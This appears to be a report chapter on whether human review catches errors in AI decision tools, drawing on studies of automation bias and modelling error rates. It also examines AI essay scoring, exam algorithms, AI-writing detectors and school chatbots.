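A benefits office that can't get a guaranteed error rate into its contract for an AI tool may rely on its staff to catch errors instead. The director of a hypothetical office could argue that the tool needs no testing before launch because a caseworker will check every recommendation before it takes effect. Her argument works only if caseworkers notice most of the tool's mistakes and accept nearly all of its correct recommendations.

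### Errors of commission and omission

A caseworker makes an error of commission when she follows wrong advice from an AI tool. For example, she might refuse a claimant because the tool gave him a low score, although a doctor's letter in the file says he can't stand for more than ten minutes. She makes an error of omission when she misses something because the tool did not flag it, such as a forged letter she would have spotted if she had read the file unaided.

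To measure errors of commission, researchers often let people decide alone, then show them the advice and let them change their answer. A switch from a right answer to wrong advice is the clearest sign of automation bias, because the person had just got the case right alone. Errors of omission are harder to measure. Researchers have to compare people with and without an aid to see who notices more of the problems the aid fails to mention.

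*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 doctors with CORA, an AI assistant that answers medical questions and cites its sources. In 48 of the 736 decisions the doctors made, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. The doctor gave up the right answer in 17 of those 48, which is 2% of all decisions but 35% of the decisions in which this error was possible. The 2% figure is low partly because CORA was usually right, so an office that wants to know whether its staff would protect claimants from a bad tool needs the 35% figure.

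### From the cockpit to the clinic

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some students also had a computer aid that pointed out problems and recommended actions. The aid was usually right, but only the gauges were always right. Students with the aid missed more of the problems it failed to mention than students without it did. They also followed wrong recommendations that the gauges contradicted.

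Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed studies of medical decision software in 2012. In 6 to 11% of cases in those studies, clinicians abandoned a correct judgement to follow the software's wrong advice, according to Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). Unlike a language model, that software could not write a fluent argument for its advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent writing makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly.

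### Experts who follow wrong advice

In their own experiment, Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates on the screen. When they had no time limit, their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 with the AI.

The AI looks less helpful when a laboratory has to make a decision. One DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of that threshold. Of 560 judgements, 29 changed from wrong to right after correct advice, and 38 (7%) changed from right to wrong after wrong advice. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 changes may have been ordinary inconsistency. A benefits tool could similarly make caseworkers' assessments more accurate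 on average but push borderline claimants to the wrong side of the eligibility threshold.

The experts had a ten-second deadline for half of the images. They switched to wrong advice 19 times with the deadline and 19 times without it. But when they switched, their estimates were off by an average of 28 points with the deadline and 19 points without it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect among 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

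Training people to use AI does not reliably prevent automation bias. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, and the others scored 85%. Both groups had advice, so the trial doesn't show how much of the gap came from bad advice and how much from the loss of good advice. The doctors who received errors might have scored about as badly without AI.

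### Mistakes that reviewers miss

Reviewers catch some mistakes much more easily than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and knew which were wrong. The workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of a table. When spotting an error required understanding the rules for counting emissions, they caught only 31%.

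The most damaging errors in disability claims probably resemble those misapplied rules. A caseworker will notice that the tool has confused two dates, but she may miss that it treated one good day in the medical notes as evidence that the claimant can work every day.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites a different, better-known result from this experiment as evidence that people correct AI less often when a correction takes extra effort. Workers who had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion did reject fewer suggestions. But they also rejected fewer correct ones, so their accuracy was no lower, at 68% compared with 66% for workers who could reject a figure without replacing it.

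The result is relevant to the Home Office's IPIC tool, which requires officials to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. The extra work probably reduces rejections. Whether it makes the final decisions worse depends on how many of the rejections it deters would have been right.

Sources attached to a recommendation can help or mislead a reviewer. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors' accuracy rose from 71% to 83% after they saw CORA's answers and citations. When doctors had the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The samples are small, and the doctors may have been less sure of their answers to the questions where a citation looked convincing. Still, an office should not assume that a tool is safe because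 it quotes the claimant's file.

Warnings about bias in the tool may not make people more independent either. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 members of the public to grant or deny parole in cases based on real criminal records. The researchers made the AI's recommendations right in exactly half of the cases. Participants were right in about 60% of cases whether they worked alone, with the AI, or with the AI and a chart of its supposed racial bias. They agreed with the AI in 59% of decisions without the chart and 57% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Someone who ignored the advice would have agreed with it about half of the time, so the AI seems to have influenced people a little.

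The study's title refers to another finding, that the gap between participants' accuracy on Black and white candidates averaged 27 percentage points when they worked alone and 11 points with the charts. Daish and colleagues treat this as a gain in fairness, but each participant made 8 decisions alone and 32 with the charts. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers did not matter, but smaller samples produce larger gaps by chance. At 60% accuracy, chance would produce an average gap of about 27 points with four decisions per group and about 14 points with sixteen, which is close to the gaps observed.

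### Who resists wrong advice

Some groups resist wrong advice fairly well. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 university-educated people of a similar age from nine countries. Participants saw an aircraft for a few seconds and decided whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

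In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. For trials with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues found rates of about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

The cadets also changed their answer more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The description made little difference to the comparison group. An office could give caseworkers the same kind of information only if it has tested its tool and measured the error rate.

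The comparison doesn't show that military training made the difference. The cadets identified more aircraft correctly in practice rounds and knew more about AI, and they took part in 2025, three years after the others. The experiment also left out errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only if they received advice.

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected correct suggestions more often.

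### When people reject good advice

Reviewers can also do harm by overruling a tool that is right. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when it did better than the human alternative. This tendency is called algorithm aversion.

Doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study erred more often by doubting CORA too much than by trusting it too much. In 171 decisions, the doctor was wrong at first and CORA was right, and in 61 of those the doctor did not adopt CORA's answer. Doctors gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong advice 17 times.

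Kahn and colleagues also report much more aversion than bias, with both groups rejecting correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure may be inflated, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer and there was nothing to reject. The comparison group had 702 people with five easy rounds each, and about four ninths of those rounds came with AI advice. That makes about 1,560 rounds with advice, close to the 1,592 in the analysis.

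*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all tested experts on tasks suited to their work. Five of the nine that did used paid online workers, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend and could earn more by finishing quickly. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors rarely switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one when the AI made a mistake. The mammogram study shows that experts can also be badly misled, but figures from online workers may well overstate how often a trained caseworker would defer to an AI.

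In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments on public-sector decisions in the Netherlands. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In an experiment with 904 people, participants followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. They did not find this pattern among 1,345 civil servants, whom they tested soon after a national scandal over discriminatory fraud detection in childcare benefits. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias.

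This is good evidence that officials don't trust algorithms more than they trust people. It is weaker evidence that human review catches errors, because an official who defers equally to both can still approve a machine's mistakes.

### Whether people and AI do better together

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments to test whether people and AI do better together than either does alone, which could justify keeping a human reviewer. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making decisions, while those that involved creating content tended to show gains. Combining the two usually helped when people were better than the AI, but adding people usually made the results worse when the AI was better.

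Several medical trials fit this pattern. In one, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model helps doctors diagnose written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, of the 50 doctors involved, those with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

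Later trials found more benefit from combining doctors with AI. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors with GPT-4 made better treatment decisions in a 2025 trial, but took longer. In a 2026 trial, doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

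GPT-4 is now more than three years old and much weaker than current models. As models improve, human reviewers are more likely to be less accurate than the tools they check. If a test on the office's own claims shows that a tool is more accurate than staff, that may be a reason to review fewer of its decisions. Without such a test, the director can't know whether her caseworkers' review would make the tool's decisions better or worse.

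### What review does to 10,000 cases

Suppose a tool decides 10,000 cases and gets 8% of them wrong, which is 800 errors. Reviewers catch and correct 40% of the errors, so 480 remain. They also overturn 2% of the 9,200 correct outputs, which adds 184 new errors and brings the total to 664. Staff deciding the same cases alone with a 6% error rate would make 600 errors.

If $m$ is the tool's error rate, $c$ the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and $f$ the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly overturn, the share of cases that end wrongly is

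$$m(1-c) + (1-m)f$$

Small changes in the reviewers' performance can change which process is better:

| Process | Tool's errors that remain | Errors that reviewers add | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Reviewers catch 40%, overturn 2% | 480 | 184 | 664 |
| Reviewers catch 60%, overturn 2% | 320 | 184 | 504 |
| Reviewers catch 40%, overturn 5% | 480 | 460 | 940 |
| Staff alone | – | – | 600 |

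If reviewers overturn 2% of the tool's correct outputs, they have to catch at least 48% of its errors to match the staff working alone. If suspicion leads them to overturn 5% of correct outputs, the tool does worse with review than without it.

A better tool does not always make review more useful. If the tool were wrong in only 2% of 10,000 cases, it would make 200 errors. The same reviewers would catch 80 of them but add 196, leaving 316 errors, more than the tool made without review. They would probably also catch a smaller share of the tool's errors, because people tend to relax when a system is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found more automation bias with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

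Reviewers' performance also depends on how much time they have. If a caseworker needs 30 minutes to decide a case from scratch, and an office buys a tool to save 80% of that time, six minutes are left to review each case. That may be enough to check that the tool has the right claimant and has added up the right figures, but it isn't enough to read 60 pages of medical notes and form an independent view.

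The office might reasonably accept 64 extra errors to save 4,000 hours, especially if people are losing their homes while they wait. It could use some of those hours to correct errors. But a director who believes that the reviewers have made the tool safe doesn't know that she is accepting more wrong decisions in exchange for speed.

### Oversight policies and blame

In 2022 the legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, which is to notice when an algorithm is wrong and overrule it. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms that they could not otherwise justify.

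In the example above, review helps if the agency would have used the tool anyway, because reviewers cut the tool's errors from 800 to 664. Green's argument concerns the case where the agency would have kept its old process without the promise of review. Staff working alone would have made 600 errors, so in that case the promise of review led to 64 more.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, to provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and then to let the public examine that justification. This would make the agency responsible for a decision that oversight policies often leave to individual caseworkers.

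*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that research on oversight focuses too much on the person who operates the system. Even if a caseworker exercises good judgement, the claimant still needs to be able to understand and question the decision.

Human review also affects who gets blamed. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how people can blame an operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand in such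 conditions, lost control and received much of the blame.

A caseworker with six minutes per file is in a similar position. If she signs a wrongful refusal and the claimant wins on appeal, her manager might send her on a training course without changing the tool or the workload. Her name on the letter then mainly helps the office explain its mistakes.

Some agencies may soon lack the staff even to sign off on AI output. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager at the US Department of Agriculture, who told a conference in October that "we just don't have the resources anymore". Rojas was talking about AI tools and agents in government IT, not decisions about benefits, and he wanted the agents to have minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection disagreed and favoured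 keeping humans in the loop.

Rojas's remark is a problem for any plan that assumes human review will be permanent. Reviewers' jobs are easy to cut when a budget shrinks, particularly if the tool appears to be working. If the office has never tested the tool, it has no evidence that the tool can run safely without reviewers.

### What helps reviewers

Reviewers are more likely to think for themselves if they make a decision before seeing the tool's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021, along with other designs meant to prevent quick agreement, such as making people wait for the advice. The designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but people liked them less. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* reports that doctors were more easily misled by wrong suggestions that appeared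 early.

Deciding first is only a partial remedy. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the doctors all recorded their own answer before they saw CORA's. When their answer was right and CORA's was wrong, they still gave up their answer 35% of the time. Deciding first also takes time, and a caseworker who spends 30 minutes deciding a case before she looks at the tool saves no time by using it. An office could use the method on a random 500 of its 10,000 cases, which would take 250 hours. It could also use those cases to measure how accurate the caseworkers are without the tool.

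Planted errors can show whether reviewers are paying attention. The office takes old claims with known answers, attaches wrong recommendations to some and mixes them all into the normal queue. Bengio and colleagues mention a similar idea, "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests whether its staff depend too much on AI. Staff should know that the office plants errors, though not which cases contain them, and no planted decision should reach a real claimant.

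The test needs enough cases to show whether reviewers catch the 48% of errors they need to. If they catch 40 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 30% to 50%, so the office still wouldn't know. If they catch 160 of 400, the range narrows to about 35% to 45%, which is below 48%. At six minutes each, 400 cases take 40 hours.

The planted errors also have to resemble the tool's real ones. In Beck and colleagues' study, workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of misapplied rules, so an office that planted only typing mistakes would badly overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors. Offices should also include recommendations known to be correct, to measure how often reviewers overturn them.

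Extra pay may do less for accuracy than extra time. Beck and colleagues' bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference, although it was only £0.75. Workers who took longer were somewhat more accurate once the researchers adjusted for other differences, but the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. People can work slowly because they are careful or because they are confused, so giving everyone a few more minutes may not help much.

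The office might make fewer errors if it reviewed some cases properly and left the rest unreviewed. Suppose it spends its 1,000 hours on 2,000 reviews of 30 minutes each, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see. If those 2,000 cases contain half of the tool's 800 errors, the reviewers correct 320 and introduce 32 new ones. That leaves 512 errors, fewer than the 664 with six-minute checks or the 600 with staff alone.

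This plan leaves 8,000 people with a decision that no official has checked, which may be unlawful if any of those decisions are refusals. It also works only if the office knows which cases the tool tends to get wrong. If the office picked the 2,000 at random, about 709 errors would remain, more than with the six-minute checks. To identify the error-prone cases, the office would have to test the tool on past claims, and the director had hoped her reviewers would make that testing unnecessary.

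## Schools: scoring, cheating detection and ratings of pupils

Texas and Massachusetts both tested essay-scoring software on old school test answers before using it to score new ones. Los Angeles launched a chatbot with great publicity and switched it off three months later. Whether launches like these were premature depends on what each institution knew at the time, who chose the launch date and whether bad results could have stopped the project.

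### Why teachers and states want help

A teacher with 150 pupils who spends ten minutes on each essay needs 25 hours to mark one assignment. A language model can score 150 essays for between 2 cents and $1.08, according to *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026). Cheap marking could let pupils write more often and get comments while they still remember what they wrote. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, US teachers who used AI at least weekly estimated that it saved them 5.9 hours a week.

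States have the same problem on a larger scale. In 2023 Texas redesigned its standardised test, STAAR, to include six to seven times as many written answers. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that the Texas Education Agency hired about 6,000 temporary scorers that year. The agency expected automated scoring to reduce that number to fewer than 2,000 the next year and to save $15 million to $20 million a year.

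### How Texas trains and checks its scoring engine

Texas's scoring engine, which is not a chatbot, learns to score a particular question from thousands of pupils' answers that people have already scored. It measures features of those answers, such as spelling, sentence structure and meaning, and learns which features go with which scores. Its developers hold back some of the answers from training and compare the engine's scores on them with the human ones.

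The usual measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. Testing specialists generally want at least 0.70 before an engine scores real exams.

The engine scores every answer in the live test, and people then rescore at least a quarter of them, including a random sample, unusual-looking answers, and answers the engine scored with low confidence. The human score replaces the engine's. In spring 2024 the engine processed 9.7 million reading and writing answers, and people gave the final score for about 28% of them.

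The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* compares the engine with human scorers on the random sample. Two people gave an essay the same rating 60% to 74% of the time, depending on the school grade and the quality they were rating. The engine's component models matched a person about as often, so by this measure the engine did roughly as well as the human scoring it replaced.

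However, the agreement figures leave out essays that the engine automatically scores as zero. These are essays of eight words or fewer and essays that mostly copy the question or reading passage. Together they made up about 15% of third-grade essays. Nobody checks these zeros unless a school asks for a rescore.

### What the Texas rescores show

In December 2023, when the engine first scored live answers, more pupils got zero. The agency blamed a stricter scoring guide and the large number of pupils retaking the test. Several school districts blamed the engine and asked for people to rescore their pupils' answers. Requests to rescore reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, according to *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026).

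The 2026 reviews raised more than 13,300 scores, about one for every five requests. That rate alone doesn't show that the engine scores badly, because a review can only raise a score or leave it unchanged. If two people disagree about a third of the time, a second reading will be higher about a sixth of the time by chance. Districts also choose answers for review that look underscored.

Human scorers gave the original score in 42% of the corrected cases, although they do only about a quarter of the scoring. This doesn't prove that they are worse than the engine, because the engine passes them the hardest answers. For a fair comparison, the agency would need a panel to rescore a random sample of answers without knowing whether a person or the engine had scored them first.

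In 2025, the Dallas school district submitted about 450 third-grade STAAR tests for rescoring and 85% came back higher, nearly 40% of them by four points or more on a ten-point scale, according to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). About 70% of the third-grade tests submitted statewide also went up. Chance can't easily explain the Dallas results. The cause could be the scoring engine, the automatic zeros or how schools chose the tests.

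At one Dallas high school, these corrections moved seven pupils from failing English to passing, and one of them could stay in an athletics period with the basketball team. A rescore costs $50 if the score doesn't change, and the school's principal doubted that many of his pupils' parents would risk the money.

A court ruled against districts that had challenged the scoring system. The chief justice reasoned that a rescore can show whether a person and the engine agree, but not necessarily which of them is right.

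Simple marking by fixed rules can also go wrong. In September 2026 Texas gave extra credit to about 27,200 pupils for short typed answers that the marking engine had not scored, according to Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026). An agency spokesman gave the example of accepting "ferst" for "first".

On the evidence available at launch, Texas does not clearly seem to have handed scoring to the engine too early. The agency had tested the engine on answers from spring 2023, all of which people had scored, according to ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*. The redesign and the cost of scorers explain the timing, and it would be an inference to say that the agency also felt pressure to look modern. Poor results on one question could lead the agency to retrain the engine or use more human scorers. Abandoning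 the engine would be harder, because the state would need four to five times as many scorers.

### The scoring error in Massachusetts

Massachusetts moved more slowly. In *Preliminary Information on Automated Test Scoring*, Riley (2018), the education commissioner, told the state's education board that automated scoring could return results sooner and eventually save money. Riley also mentioned that other states had begun to use it, which might have been a sign of imitation. However, the state then had the scoring engine rescore close to 400,000 old answers and looked at the results for different groups of pupils. The engine met the state's criteria on nearly all measures, according to the Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019).

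Despite careful earlier testing, a technical problem in 2025 caused the system to misscore about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, in 145 districts. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed in July that pupils' scores did not fit their essays. One essay had received zero out of seven, and a district official who reread it gave it a six. The state had sent districts preliminary results so that they could report such problems, and it resolved this one by early August.

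The state also has people rescore 10% of essays in grades 3 to 8. A random check of that size would cover some 75,000 essays, including about 140 of the 1,400 with bad scores. So few errors would barely change the average agreement rate, and the state would notice them only if it investigated individual large disagreements. The state released preliminary results to people who knew the pupils, and one of them found the error. The problem was poor monitoring more than a premature launch.

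A state can also delegate scoring to machines gradually. Around 2016 New Jersey had one person and one machine score each piece of writing. By 2025 a machine alone scored about 90% of essays, according to Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*. Scott Marion of the Center for Assessment, a consulting firm, said he was comfortable with about 80%.

### Language models as graders

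Teachers who ask a chatbot to mark essays do so without a scoring engine trained on thousands of answers to the same question. Rangel and Davalos tested this approach on 1,000 essays by US pupils in grades 6 to 10, which human raters had scored from 1 to 6. They used 18 open-weight models, which schools can run on their own computers to keep pupils' work private. The models were given the official scoring guide but no marked examples. Rangel and Davalos also used 100 marked essays to adjust some of the scores to the way human raters used the scale.

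| Who or what gives the score | Agreement with human raters (QWK) |
|---|---|
| Another human rater | 0.745 |
| Best open-weight model | 0.604 |
| Essay length alone, adjusted using 100 marked essays | 0.688 |
| Three best open-weight models plus length, adjusted the same way | 0.758 |

The models gave too many middling scores. On average, they gave 4.0 to essays that people scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that people scored 1. A teacher who relied on these scores could overlook both the strongest writers and the pupils who most needed help.

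That a word count can predict human scores well is also a reason to doubt agreement with human raters as a measure of a model's quality. Raters gave longer essays much higher scores, perhaps because good writers have more to say, or perhaps because length impresses tired raters. If raters were partly swayed by length itself, a fairer model could agree with them less.

Commercial models may already score essays as well as people do. Claude Fable 5.1 reached a QWK of 0.748 without any marked examples. The test used only 50 essays, so the model's true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.85.

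A good result at one institution may not carry over to another. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had three models mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The best method reached a QWK, a measure of agreement with human markers, of 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan. No model or prompt was best at all three universities. Combining the models didn't help much, because all three were too generous to weak work and too harsh on strong work. The researchers chose these models in March 2026, and newer ones may do better.

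A pupil's mark can also depend heavily on which model the school uses. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared 12 models and found a gap of 219 points between the harshest and the most lenient on a Brazilian exam marked out of 1,000. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two older open models marked essays down for informal or non-native phrasing, although similar changes in phrasing had little effect on their marks in mathematics.

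### England's exam algorithm of 2020

In March 2020, the government cancelled exams in England because of the pandemic. The regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model rather than a language model to calculate grades for A-levels, the exams that decide most university places.

Teachers sent Ofqual the grade they thought each pupil would have achieved, and ranked the pupils in each subject. For most classes, the model did not use the suggested grades. It took the school's results in the subject over the previous three years, adjusted them for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams, and assigned the resulting grades in order of rank. If nobody at a school had achieved an A in chemistry for three years, even an excellent pupil ranked first might get a B.

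When results came out on 13 August, about 39% of A-level grades were lower than teachers had suggested. Able pupils at schools with weak past results were especially at risk of being marked down, and some pupils lost university places. Private schools benefited because they had more very small classes, where the model used teachers' grades, which were generally more generous. Scotland had already dropped a similar system. After protests, the government withdrew the calculated grades on 17 August and gave pupils their teachers' grades wherever those were higher.

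Ofqual had tested its models by predicting 2019 grades. But it had no teachers' rankings for that year, so it ranked pupils by their actual exam marks, which made the test easier than the real task. The test also couldn't show whether it was fair to limit a pupil's grade because of how earlier pupils had done.

Universities needed grades in August, and ministers had told Ofqual to keep national results close to those of earlier years. Social pressure to adopt fashionable technology played little part in the launch of its grading model. Ofqual had no trial period in which bad results could have stopped the model, but the teachers' grades were already on file, which helped the government switch to them in four days.

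### Software that looks for AI writing

Schools also use software to judge whether a pupil or an AI wrote an essay. Many early detectors measured how easily a language model could predict each word, and treated predictable text as a sign of AI. Newer ones are trained on large collections of human and AI writing. Both kinds estimate a probability from the style of the text. Teachers can check a suspicion of plagiarism by comparing the essay with its source, but they can't check a detector's estimate this way because an AI-written essay has no source.

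People writing in a second language tend to use more common words and simpler sentences, which makes their text predictable. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they rarely did so with essays by American eighth-graders.

The best detectors have since improved a great deal, so the 61% figure is out of date for them. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested three commercial detectors and one open-source detector on nearly 2,000 passages. The most accurate, Pangram, made almost no mistakes on medium and long texts, while the open-source detector wrongly flagged a large share of human writing.

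As with fraud flags, small error rates matter when few people cheat. If AI wrote 20 of 1,000 essays, a detector that caught 18 of them might also wrongly flag 1% of the rest, or about ten honest pupils. At that rate, a pupil who hands in 40 pieces of honest work a year would have a 33% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, since a pupil whose natural style resembles AI writing may be flagged repeatedly, and a teacher could mistake the second flag for confirmation of the first.

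Vanderbilt University did a similar calculation in August 2023 before it disabled the detector made by Turnitin, a company that sells plagiarism software. The university had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, so a 1% error rate would have meant about 750 false flags. Turnitin had added the detector to software the university already used, with less than a day's notice and at first no way to turn it off. This is unusually good evidence that the vendor wanted the launch on that date.

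Cheating may no longer be rare. Corsi and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of British undergraduates had used generative AI to prepare assessed work. But some of that use is allowed, such as asking for criticism of a draft, so even a perfect detector of AI text could not show whether a pupil had broken the rules.

### The Los Angeles chatbot

Pressure to look modern is easier to see in Los Angeles than in any of the scoring systems. In August 2023 Alberto Carvalho, then superintendent of the city's schools, announced a chatbot called "Ed" in a speech at the Walt Disney Concert Hall. *AI Chatbot ‘Ed’ Will Be L.A. Unified’s Newest Student Adviser, Superintendent Says* (Blume, 2023) describes it as an adviser that would tell parents about their children's grades, test results and attendance, point pupils to suitable resources and encourage them to keep working. Ed did not grade anyone,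 so the case is better evidence of pressure to look modern than of schools delegating judgement to AI.

At the launch in March 2024, Carvalho promised a level of personalisation never seen anywhere in the world. "We know it will succeed," he said, according to The Markup (2024). The district had hired a start-up called AllHere to build Ed for up to $6 million over five years. Education Week (2024) reports that people held up the district as a trailblazer that March, before it had any results.

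In June AllHere ran short of money and furloughed most of its staff. The district, which had paid about $3 million, switched off the chatbot and said it had known of no warning signs about the company's finances. In July the Los Angeles Times (2024) had trouble finding anyone who had used any part of the system since its launch. A district spokesperson refused to answer The Markup's questions about the chatbot's performance.

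The publicity is well documented, but the claim that a wish for publicity led the district to launch early is an inference. It is clearer that the collapse of the vendor, AllHere, stopped the project, rather than poor results. Prosecutors later charged AllHere's founder with defrauding investors, according to Briefly's *How LAUSD Supt. Carvalho's bet on AI went bust*. Carvalho resigned in June 2026 during an FBI investigation into the project. KLVI AM 560's *Carvalho Resigns As L.A. Schools Superintendent* (2026) reported that he denied wrongdoing and had not been charged.

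### Ratings of soft skills

Some schools may soon use AI to rate qualities that are harder to define than good writing. In July 2026 the company Legend.org bought the Mastery Transcript Consortium, a network of about 400 schools that replace A–F grades with ratings of skills such as communication and collaboration. Legend.org is developing tools to help teachers make those ratings, according to The 74's *The schools turning to AI to rate students beyond standard grades* (2026). For example, AI could judge communication from a pupil's tone of voice, posture and eye contact in a recorded presentation.

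As of September 2026, educators and researchers were still working out which indicators to use for these skills. Until they settle on some, nobody can measure how accurately a tool rates pupils on them. Eye contact is an especially doubtful sign of good communication, because some autistic pupils avoid it and cultures differ over when it is polite. A tool that measured eye contact perfectly could still rate autistic pupils and pupils from some cultures unfairly.

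The company's co-founder, Matt Sornson, says that the AI will make only a "first pass" and the teacher will always choose the final grade. That is better than automatic grading, although automation bias could influence the teacher's choice. Schools still have time to compare the AI's ratings with teachers' independent ones before the ratings have any consequences.

### A randomised trial of AI in teaching

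Schools can also test how pupils are affected when teachers get AI help with their own work. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reports on a trial with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at a chain of private schools in Turkey. In spring 2025, researchers gave a random group of the teachers a ChatGPT-based assistant adapted to the national curriculum. Over ten weeks, these teachers used it mainly to write lecture notes, assignments and exams.

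Pupils of these teachers found their classes somewhat less interesting, enjoyable and important than other pupils did. Average scores on outside exams did not change, but scores fell among pupils whose teachers had been getting weaker results before the trial. Alp Sungu, who led the study, suspects that stronger teachers revise what the AI produces while weaker ones use it as it is. The researchers could not check this because they did not observe lessons or examine the materials.

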